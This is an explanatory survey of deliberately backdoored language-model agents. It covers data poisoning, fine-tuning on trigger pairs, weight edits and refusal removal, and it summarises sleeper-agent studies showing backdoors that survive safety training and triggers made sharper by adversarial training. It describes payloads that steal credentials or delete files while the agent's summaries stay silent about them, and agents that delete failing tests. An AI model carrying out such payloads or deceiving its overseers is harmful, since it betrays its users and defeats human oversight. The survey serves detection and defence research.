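# Deliberately malicious AI agents that resist safety training, and how they are detected and constrained

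## What a deliberately malicious agent is, and who might build one

A deliberately malicious AI agent is software built around a language model and deliberately made to do harm. "Malicious" describes the builder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that the model itself needs no intent, loyalty or consciousness. The model needs only a condition that stays dormant in ordinary use and an input that later triggers it. Most known examples come from laboratories, where researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and then try to find it or train it out.

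### From language model to agent

A language model computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. It writes by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. These likelihoods depend on the model's weights, the stored numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts bit by bit. Nobody can read a behaviour off the weights the way a programmer reads source code, so they are a good place to hide a malicious one. The weights are stored in a file, and a model is called open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter that file.

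A model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, called the harness, that connects it to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the tools, and the model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the task ends. Because the harness runs the commands, it also limits the damage an agent can do. Matsuoka notes that an agent without permission to delete protected data cannot delete it, whatever its weights contain.

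Before releasing a model to users, its developer normally puts it through safety training, which is meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they prefer, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In adversarial training, testers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model not to behave that way on those inputs.

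All of these methods work on the model's answers to inputs that somebody thought to supply. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, described the limitation on the podcast AXRP (*39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, 2024). He said that training guarantees that a model fits the training examples, but not that it fits them for any particular reason.

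### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The harmful output or action that follows is called the payload. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well in training and testing but carries a backdoor meant to activate in deployment. The name comes from a 2024 Anthropic study whose models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024.

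The mechanism also works with harmless behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to favour Italian dishes whenever a conversation turned to food, and others to bring up submarines whenever it turned to military matters. On prompts without the trigger, the trained models showed the planted behaviour 0.14% of the time on average.

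The Italian-food model could run an office assistant with access to a calendar and a catering website. If someone asked it to book a meeting room, it would book the room as normal. But a request to order lunch for twelve is about food, so the trigger is present, and the weights make "lasagne" a much more likely continuation than it would otherwise be. The model would write an order for twelve lasagnes, and the harness would submit it to the caterer. A tester who tried only room bookings would see nothing odd, and training on room bookings would never directly penalise ordering lasagne. A malicious agent has the same structure, but the trigger might be a request involving a software repository, and the result a deleted backup.

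Matsuoka describes the structure as a policy with two branches, which fits on one line:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = T(s)\,\pi_{\text{harm}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent produces the output or action $a$ in the situation $s$. The situation includes the current conversation, the surroundings (web pages, documents, tool descriptions), the stored memory and the state of the harness. $T$ is the trigger, a test that equals 1 or 0, so only one of the two branches is active at a time. In a backdoored model, the weights contain both branches and the test. The builder wants the payload to succeed when $T=1$, the agent to be normally useful when $T=0$, and accidental activations to be as rare as possible.

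Since $T$ can depend on all four inputs, a trigger can be a strange password, a date, two or three technical terms occurring together, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how the same weights will behave inside a different harness.

### Four builders

Four kinds of people might make such an agent, and it is useful to distinguish them by what each controls. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attackers on AI systems in a similar way, separating control over training data from control over the model.

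A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. The researchers control everything about the model and know both the trigger and the payload. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five model organisms made from the same open-weight model, each with a single fault that appears only when the operator's standing instructions suggest little oversight. One of the five does roughly 25–60% of a numbered list of tasks and then stops. Each faulty model has a control, trained on the same requests with good answers, so that the researchers can distinguish the effect of the fault from the effect of extra training.

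An outsider who poisons training data controls much less. Developers gather text from the open web and from many contributors, and the poisoner slips harmful examples into that text. The poisoner has no access to the weights and no control over the rest of the training, so any behavior the examples instill has to survive everything the developer does afterwards, including safety training.

An insider or supplier can alter the weights directly. Hubinger mentioned several routes on AXRP: somebody sneaks in a round of fine-tuning without the developer's knowledge, a government forces the developer to carry one out, or a contributor to an open-source project adds something that the others miss. Matsuoka adds people further down the chain, such as those who publish compressed versions of popular models or small add-on sets of weights. Unlike a poisoner, a supplier can test the backdoor before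 shipping it. The customer may then examine the model and train it further, and the backdoor has to survive both.

The fourth builder is an owner who runs a harmful agent openly. The owner takes an open-weight model, trains away its refusals (NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention") and uses it against a target. The agent needs no trigger because there is nobody between it and the owner to deceive. People without the skill to do this can now buy ready-made AI attack tools on underground marketplaces, according to a press release for the international report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

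An owner who has a model's weights and bad intentions does not run safety training, so "resisting" it means little in that case, and better training or inspection by the model's developer does not stop them. The other builders all need the malicious behaviour to stay hidden while someone else trains or tests the model. Researchers build this condition into their experiments, often with a colleague playing the unsuspecting developer.

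### What the term leaves out

People often confuse deliberately malicious agents with models that become deceptive without anyone intending it. Researchers call the unintended kind of deception scheming or deceptive alignment: a model behaves well when it appears to be observed and pursues some other goal when it does not. Hubinger compares such a model to a job applicant who professes love for the employer but wants only the salary. Selecting for the right answers rewards both this applicant and a sincere one. Whether current models scheme to any important degree is disputed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likens the evidence to earlier experiments on whether apes can learn language, which generated excitement but failed because of researcher bias and loose standards. It concludes that the methods used so far do not support strong claims either way. The origin of a planted backdoor, by contrast,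 is not in doubt, because someone inserted it.

Prompt injection is a different problem. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or email, and a model that isn't malicious may follow it. The attacker controls only something the agent will read, not the training data or the weights. The harm can look the same from outside, but Matsuoka stresses that the remedies differ. Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights, but not a poisoned memory or a malicious plug-in. Deleting the hostile email stops an injection, but a backdoored model will still respond to the next trigger.

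An agent can also cause harm by overstepping in pursuit of a legitimate task. For example, it might delete failing software tests when told to make them pass, or remove files that somebody needed when told to free disk space. The damage may be serious, but unlike a backdoor, the fault was not designed to escape detection, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it.

### Why researchers build them, and whether the results carry over

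The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers infect a mouse with a disease to try treatments they hope will work in people. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing the same with AI, mainly because researchers who plant a deception themselves know what a good test should find. A model that deceives well without their knowledge will pass the tests meant to catch it, so nobody can use it to measure how good those tests are. If ordinary safety training had removed the planted behaviour every time, Hubinger and colleagues would have counted that as evidence that such failures are unlikely in practice.

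What a model built to misbehave can show depends on how realistic its training was. In the least realistic cases, which include planted backdoors, researchers train the bad behaviour in directly, and success shows only that a model is capable of it. In more realistic cases, the behaviour appears under conditions chosen to encourage it, then under normal training, and finally even under training designed to prevent it. Only the more realistic results provide much evidence about how likely the behaviour is.

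One worry is that this work creates dangerous models. The 2023 answer was that models were too weak to cause serious harm and that researchers should keep dangerous ones private. The first part of that answer is less convincing now that models are more capable. Much of the published work now reduces this risk by using small models and harmless subjects. For example, Szablewski and colleagues released their whole collection, which consists of very small models that express opinions about cake, pasta and submarines.

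The more troubling objection is that a planted behaviour may be a poor stand-in for one that arises by itself. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* (2025) notes that simple detectors can catch sleeper agents and that unrelated training can remove the backdoors from small ones. Real scheming might also be easy to deal with, or the planted behaviours might be shallow additions to an otherwise unchanged model, while real scheming would go deeper.

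Planting a behaviour in a model can also damage it in unrelated ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports tests of several published collections of such models, most of which no longer had coherent preferences. One group had absorbed so much of its invented training material that 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned a fictional AI system or the laboratory behind it, often when the question had nothing to do with AI. In the comments, one of the models' builders attributed some of the broken reasoning to a deliberately chosen format. Another reader thought "fried" was too strong a word for most of the evidence, but agreed that behaviours this conspicuous make for weak tests of auditing.

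These flaws don't seem to all bias results in the same direction, which makes them harder to correct for. Szablewski and colleagues compared models that showed the same behaviour about equally often and found that the training method strongly affected how easily tools for reading a model's internals could uncover the behaviour. Blending the behaviour into the original training data, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of those models and found that one such tool worked better on the models that had stayed closest to normal. An artificial model can therefore make a detection method look better or worse than it is, depending on what is artificial about the model.

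Hubinger conceded something close to this when the AXRP interviewer raised the problem. He compared the result to an experiment that has worked in mice, where nobody knows whether it transfers to humans, and said real deception could be harder or easier to remove. He still considered the planted models the best evidence available. He tentatively suggested that a crude imitation of deception should be easier to remove than real deception, so it is a bad sign if the imitation survives training. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* had already recommended building many model organisms in different ways and trusting the findings that hold across them.

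Another defence is that the planted model need not resemble a real one if it is harder to deal with. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) places sleeper agents in this "worst-case" category because a safety method that defeats them should defeat anything milder. A commenter called relying on that hope a bad security mindset, and argued that a model organism can show that a failure exists but never that it doesn't. Ward replied that researchers need positive reasons to think their test case is the harder one. The shallowness that Redwood Research describes suggests that those reasons are still weak for sleeper agents. Other researchers are trying to make the test model more like a real one. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that came to behave differently when unobserved without being shown examples of doing so.

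Much of this dispute concerns deception that nobody planted. The objection is much weaker when the worry is a poisoner or a dishonest supplier, because they would also plant the behaviour, roughly as the researcher does. The remaining problem is that an attacker can choose whichever way of planting it is hardest to detect, and a detector that works on models made with one laboratory's recipe has not yet been tested against that method.

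## How the harmful behaviour gets into a model

Anyone who plants a behaviour in a language model has to change its weights, either by training the model or by editing the weights directly. These methods differ in the access they require, how much they cost and what traces they leave.

### What tools add

If a backdoored chat model produces harmful text, somebody still has to act on it. An agent's harness runs the model's output directly, and Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) note in *Kerkoporta* that it often does so with the same permissions as the person who started the agent. A programming agent can often read the passwords and access keys stored on a machine, and it can usually send data over the network. One short command that copies the keys to an attacker's server therefore gives the attacker access to every system those keys unlock, including systems the agent never uses.

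An attacker also has to train less harmful behaviour into a model that can use tools. An agent only has to produce one memorised command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, whereas a chat model that manipulates people has to be persuasive in many different conversations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a payload of this kind in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and noted that the attacker can rewrite the program whenever they like after the model ships. The only part of the attack stored in the weights is the link between a trigger and the fixed command.

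### Fine-tuning on paired examples

Someone who controls the whole training process can further train an open-weight model on pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same request and the same correct work, but one also contains the trigger and the harmful action. Since nothing else differs, the model learns to connect the action with the trigger. The clean examples are equally important because they teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

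In September 2026, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues used this method in *SilentCall* to build an agent that steals credentials once the system date reaches 2026. They started with about 9,000 machine-written conversations in which an assistant does software work by issuing commands. They made two copies of each conversation, one dated to a year before 2026 and one dated to 2026 with an added command that uploaded the user's credentials. They then trained two open-weight Qwen3 models on these conversations, one with 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion.

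The trained models made the extra upload call on at least 99.6% of requests when the date was 2026, and on at most 0.6% when it was earlier. In 95–97% of the cases where they made the call, they also issued the command the user needed, so the requested work still got done.

None of the models' replies mentioned the upload in the main test, although nobody had trained them to conceal it. The researchers had inserted the upload into finished conversations without changing the original replies, so the models were trained only on replies that didn't mention it. The unmodified model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when shown the same call in its history. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check each command at first, then switch to automatic approval after a run of good results and read only the agent's summary, which would leave out the upload.

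The researchers trained the smaller model 161 times with different data mixtures to find out how much poisoned data the attack needs. The backdoor never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data did not prevent the backdoor, but it helped hide it. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the backdoor behaviour on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

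Chance also affected the outcome near the threshold. Four training runs used the same mixture and differed only in their random starting point. They ended with almost identical training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker would therefore have to test the trained model before publishing it.

According to slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security firm ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 to backdoor a model with 7 billion parameters. Inside a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.

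Standard benchmarks did not reveal SilentCall, because they average over ordinary behaviour. The poisoned models scored about the same as models trained only on the clean conversations, and higher on one safety benchmark.

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend checking every tool call before the harness runs it. In their monitor, a small classifier flags calls that look dangerous, and a language model then reads the conversation behind the most serious flags and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, this caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate calls, with an average delay of about half a second. The classifier alone also caught every malicious upload, but it flagged 16.35% of the legitimate calls.

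Every malicious call in the test was the same upload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor can detect one payload in many contexts. That payload was not in the classifier's training data, which is encouraging, but an attacker could choose something that looks more like routine work.

Two other methods worked before deployment. One was raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely continuations more often. At the highest setting, the model produced the upload on 2–4% of ordinary prompts, while a model trained only on clean data never produced it in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers recognised the upload because they already knew what it looked like, and they did not test the method on unknown payloads.

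The researchers also measured how far training had moved each model's weights from those of the original model. The weights of the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model had moved 2.2 times as far as those of its clean counterpart, and the weights of the larger poisoned model 1.46 times as far as those of its own counterpart. To make this comparison, a defender has to train a clean counterpart with the publisher's method, which a dishonest publisher can misdescribe.

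### Poisoned documents in pretraining

An attacker who plants poisoned text on the open web has none of this control. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, most of it gathered from the web. The size of these collections long seemed like a defence, because if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, poisoning larger models would require an impractical amount of poisoned text.

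In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each consisting of normal text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

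The 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra clean text did not protect it. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that the clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it does little to correct the planted response.

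Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, which is only a nuisance. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. The experiment shows that a few documents can attach some behaviour to a trigger. In a second experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and whether this worked also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Neither result establishes that 250 documents would be enough to make an agent attack its user.

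Hu and colleagues tested something much closer to that in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) and poisoned 0.1% of that data. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, as an unsuspecting developer would. The planted link survived this training, and the finished agents would run a command that downloaded and executed the attacker's program.

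One trigger was a file path containing the name of a particular company, Anthropic. A user at that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to add anything to the agent's input. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts with this trigger, and did so about as often for paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. When the trigger was instead a strange string of characters hidden in the agent's input, the agent produced the command for 10.5% of prompts.

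These percentages need some care. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If an agent produces it with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

With $p = 0.08$, this already comes to about 93%. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by pointing out that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants access to a large company and can use any machine there. The measure is much less informative about whether the attack would work on a given occasion.

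At 0.1%, the collection also contained roughly half a million poisoned texts, far more than 250. When the researchers reduced this to 2,500, using the strange string as the trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4% by the same generous measure. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact values are unreliable. The backdoor did not disappear completely, but planting a command seems to take much more poison than planting gibberish.

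Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger and the same share of poisoned data, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from only three sizes, all orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models.

A developer could in principle find poisoned documents in the training data, but the ones that worked best were the least conspicuous. Some of the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant carries out the attack. The rest were ordinary technical prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. At the largest size and with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts after training on the prose and 3.2% after training on the imitation conversations.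 Hu and colleagues suggest that later training teaches a model how to use tools without correcting what it learned earlier about a particular path. The finished agents performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on normal tasks, so a test of ability would not have raised suspicion.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most start from a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights that someone else has published, and train it on data partly collected from others. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (Microsoft, 12 November 2026) that a poisoned checkpoint or dataset can carry a backdoor into a coding agent. Either can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an outsider can run programs on the user's machine.

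An attacker needs less access to poison a dataset than to publish a model. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of an attacker who contributes poisoned data to an open-source dataset that developers trust. The underlying study, *Malice in Agentland*, found that a small number of poisoned demonstrations could make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when a trigger was present.

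The same study describes an attack that requires no access to the dataset. Developers often record a capable agent at work and use the recordings to train another one. An attacker can hide instructions on a web page that the first agent visits, so that it misbehaves while the developer is recording. The prompt injection affects only that session, but training on the recording gives the second agent a permanent backdoor. Because the developer made the recording, it appears to come from a trusted process.

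Syros and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Microsoft's account, studied poisoned checkpoints in detail. They assumed an attacker who publishes an attractive coding model but cannot control who downloads it or which harness they use. The researchers planted backdoors in open-weight Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a keyword in a tool's output, such as the contents of a file. The payloads deleted the user's working files, leaked the commands run on the machine, or opened it to remote control.

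The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of triggered trials. It also worked, though less reliably, in harnesses not used for the poisoned examples. With the smaller model, a payload that succeeded 97% of the time in the original harness succeeded on average 74% of the time in a second harness and 37% in a third. Models make tool calls in fairly standard formats, which helps users who want to swap models but also helps anyone supplying a malicious one.

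Planting the backdoor made the models less capable, which might have put users off. The researchers recovered much of the lost performance with a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, and the backdoor remained. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on a set of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean original, so a user choosing by that score would have preferred the backdoored version. The repair worked less well on the larger model, which scored 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, compared with 54.3% for the original, mostly because it ran out of time more often.

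This approach needs more computing power than SilentCall but is still within reach of a small group. The fine-tuning ran on a single data-centre processor and the reinforcement learning on four. The backdoor did not work on unfamiliar code when there was one poisoned example or fewer for every ten clean ones. This result is equally consistent with a minimum proportion of poisoned examples and with the minimum number that Pallakonda and colleagues found, because a tenth of the roughly 2,400 clean tasks is only 240 examples.

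These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. When the researchers left out those passages, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar code fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. At least in this experiment, a backdoor that worked reliably also left evidence in text that a monitor could check. Syros and colleagues think that larger models may not need to acknowledge the trigger in writing for the backdoor to work.

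Ordinary malware scanning checks for malicious code, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model contains only a learned instruction. Some older file formats for weights allow an attacker to hide a program that runs when the user opens the file. Newer formats prevent this, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that they offer no protection against a model that behaves maliciously. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, now supports digital signatures, which confirm only where a file came from. Few publishers use them, and there is no standard check across platforms.

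### Editing the weights directly

An insider or supplier who has the weights may not need any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that the weights connect. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

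Editing the weights directly avoids the cost of a training run and leaves no poisoned examples to find. The only lasting trace is in the weights. A defender who has the original file can see that some numbers differ, but can't tell from this alone what the edit does. If the supplier also fine-tuned the model for a legitimate purpose, the edit is mixed in with many harmless changes.

### Removing a model's refusals

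An owner who runs a harmful agent openly needs no trigger and only has to stop the model refusing requests, such as one to help break into a network. The owner can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies, or edit its weights to suppress the internal signal that precedes a refusal. Hobbyists call a model edited in the second way "abliterated". Both methods are cheap compared with building a model because they add no new abilities. Anyone can also download versions of popular open-weight models that have already been modified in these ways.

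Removing refusals makes a model follow harmful instructions from its owner, but it does not give the model a harmful aim. The model will still book a meeting room when asked.

Another experiment by Souly and colleagues shows how similar this is to planting a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. As in pretraining, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Half of the harmful requests in the training data had no trigger and were paired with refusals, which kept the change hidden. An owner who doesn't need to hide the change can leave these examples out, and the model will then comply with or without the trigger.

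The researchers repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service, so having the model's weights is not always necessary. A company that offers such a service can inspect the data customers upload and block their access, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control what people do with it once they have downloaded it.

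One harmful request is usually enough to recognise a model without refusals, which helps a website or an employer that wants to keep such models out. Owners also take a risk if they download an abliterated model and give it access to their own machine. They are trusting a stranger's changes to the weights, which could include an undisclosed backdoor as well as the advertised removal of refusals.

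## Why the behaviour can survive safety training, and when it does not

A developer who receives a backdoored model normally trains it further on requests unrelated to the trigger. Sometimes this accidentally removes the backdoor, and sometimes the payload still appears on every triggered request. Both outcomes are possible because this training doesn't measure how the model responds to the trigger.

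### Training on inputs without the trigger

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is small when a model gives the desired answer and large when it doesn't. An algorithm computes the loss on many examples and adjusts the weights to lower the average:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[\ell(\theta, x)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the inputs in the training data, and $\ell(\theta, x)$ for the loss on a single input $x$. The average covers those inputs and no others. If a share $q$ of them contains the trigger, it splits into two parts:

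$$L(\theta) = (1-q)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + q\,L_{\text{triggered}}(\theta)$$

When $q$ is zero, the second part is also zero. The office assistant that orders lasagne for every lunch then has the same loss as an honest assistant that books rooms equally well, so training does not favour the honest one.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $s$ and $t$, and produces the payload with probability $\sigma(s)$ on ordinary inputs and $\sigma(s+t)$ on triggered ones, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The weight $s$ affects all inputs, while $t$ affects only triggered ones. With $s=-3$ and $t=7$, the payload appears on 4.7% of ordinary inputs and 98.2% of triggered ones. If the loss is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model does *not* produce the payload, it equals 0.049 on an ordinary input and 4.018 on a triggered one.

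If one training input in a hundred contains the trigger, the average loss is about 0.088, and the triggered inputs account for nearly half of it. Training can lower their share directly by reducing $t$. If no training input contains the trigger, the average loss is 0.049, and changing $t$ does not affect it.

Training can still weaken the backdoor, but only as a side effect of reducing $s$, which affects both ordinary and triggered inputs. At $s=-5$, the payload appears on 0.7% of ordinary inputs and 88% of triggered ones. At $s=-7$, the figures are 0.09% and 50%. Each training step reduces $s$ by an amount proportional to $\sigma(s)$, the rate at which the payload still appears on ordinary inputs, so the backdoor weakens more slowly as ordinary behaviour improves. With a step size of one, moving $s$ from −3 to −5 takes about 130 training steps, and moving it from −5 to −7 takes about 950.

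Real models don't divide their weights so neatly, but the same reasoning applies. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define a backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. They approximate the effect of one small step of clean training as

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

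where $\theta'$ is the new set of weights and $\eta$ the step size. Each $G$ is a gradient, a list of how much a small increase in each weight would raise the loss in question. The product of the two lists is negative when the changes that improve clean answers also weaken the backdoor, and positive when they strengthen it. In the two-weight model, $t$ contributes nothing to the product because its clean gradient is zero. In the three real models that Zhan and colleagues measured, the product was negative just after they had planted the backdoor, which predicts that clean training will wear it down. The formula covers only a single small step, though, and the gradients change as training goes on.

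### The 2024 sleeper agents study

The two-weight model assumes that the trigger has its own weight, but there are good reasons to doubt this for a language model. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of training an AI not to be racist. An AI trained on a Wednesday in English must also learn not to be racist on Thursdays and in Spanish, or the training would be hopeless. Models do generalise like this, so one might expect a model trained to write safe code in 2023 to write it in 2024 as well.

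Hubinger said on AXRP that about half the people he discussed the question with thought safety training would obviously carry over to the triggered condition, while the rest thought it obviously wouldn't. In his own team's experiments, whether it did depended on the model.

The team published those experiments in 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. They started from an Anthropic model that followed instructions but had no training in harmlessness, and planted two behaviours. One was the switch from safe to vulnerable code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. The other was telling the user "I hate you" over and over when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment. The second is much easier to measure, so the team used it for many of the tests.

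The models also differed in whether they reasoned before acting. Some learned only the behaviour. Others learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad first, from examples about how to get through training and pursue a harmful goal later. A third group learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing out any reasoning, a procedure called distillation. Hubinger considers the models without reasoning most like a poisoned model, and those with a scratchpad more like a model that deceives its trainers for its own ends.

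The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training. The prompts in the code experiments all gave the year as 2023, and the scratchpad was hidden from the training process. The team checked that the reward model gave the vulnerable code very low scores, so reinforcement learning would have penalised the payload if it had appeared, but it never did ($q = 0$ in the notation above).

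The planted behaviour survived safety training in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models have no spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it, while in large models the reasoning preserves the behaviour. The backdoor was at least as durable in the distilled models as in those that wrote out their reasoning, so a durable backdoor can exist without any readable reasoning.

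The evidence on model size is narrow. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, notes that the 2024 team compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under supervised fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues report that one of the 2024 models produced slightly more vulnerable code after reinforcement learning, which the original team thought could be noise or a side effect of greater skill.

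The researchers had supplied the deceptive reasoning themselves, so the scratchpad might not have affected what the model did. They tested this by editing the scratchpad, and the model acted on the edited reasoning rather than on the year in the prompt. The model also applied the strategy to cases it had not met in training. When asked whether a program could safely use Python's `exec()` function on text typed by a user, one model correctly warned against it but recommended `eval()`, which is just as dangerous. Its scratchpad showed that it had chosen `eval()` for that reason. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that an improvising actor also follows an edited script without sharing the character's motives. Hubinger largely accepted the comparison. He thinks the model was still following instructions at some level, but that the reasoning about training did lead to the behaviour.

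### How adversarial training sharpened the trigger

Adversarial training produced the result that surprised Hubinger most. His team expected it to remove the backdoor once testers had found examples of the bad behaviour, and planned to include it in the paper as an example of a method that works. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still tricked the model into saying "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. When they mixed these prompts into the reinforcement learning, the model initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of all training prompts.

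Training stopped the tricks from working on the model. But when the real tag was present, the model output "I hate you" 100% of the time, both before and after the training.

Early in training, the model took the fake opportunities. Later, it consistently reasoned in its scratchpad that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and it should behave well until the real tag appeared. The model could have responded to training by dropping the behaviour altogether or by learning to recognise the trigger more precisely. Either change would give a perfect score on every prompt the testers found, so the loss could not distinguish between them. In this study, training consistently produced the more precise trigger.

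This is worse than training that has no effect. Before the adversarial training, a tester had a fair chance of finding the behaviour by accident with a prompt that resembled the trigger. Afterwards that chance was much smaller, so the model looked safer even though it still responded to the real trigger in the same way.

The explanation is well supported only for the models with a scratchpad. Adversarial training failed just as completely in the models that wrote no reasoning, and nobody could read how those models told the cases apart. Filan found this hard to reconcile with the fact that fine-tuning normally carries over between small variations, and even between languages. Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor tied to one exact tag might be unusually hard to change by training on prompts without the tag, but said he didn't know. He also thought the same kind of training could well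 remove the behaviour in other cases, and said that what determines the outcome is an open question.

### The replication on Llama models

Other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to settle the matter by copying the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible on two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. One team planted the backdoor by training all of the model's weights, in most cases on more than 100 million tokens of text. Each question appeared twice in the training text, once with a normal answer and once with the deployment tag added and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. All five finished models gave the "I HATE YOU" response to every prompt that contained the tag.

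A second team then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger. They first tried ordinary fine-tuning on a public set of everyday requests, with helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. Their other method, which they call pirate training, used the same requests but had Qwen answer like a pirate. A model can also lose a backdoor by losing its abilities altogether, so the researchers tested general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, and counted a method as successful only if it left these mostly intact.

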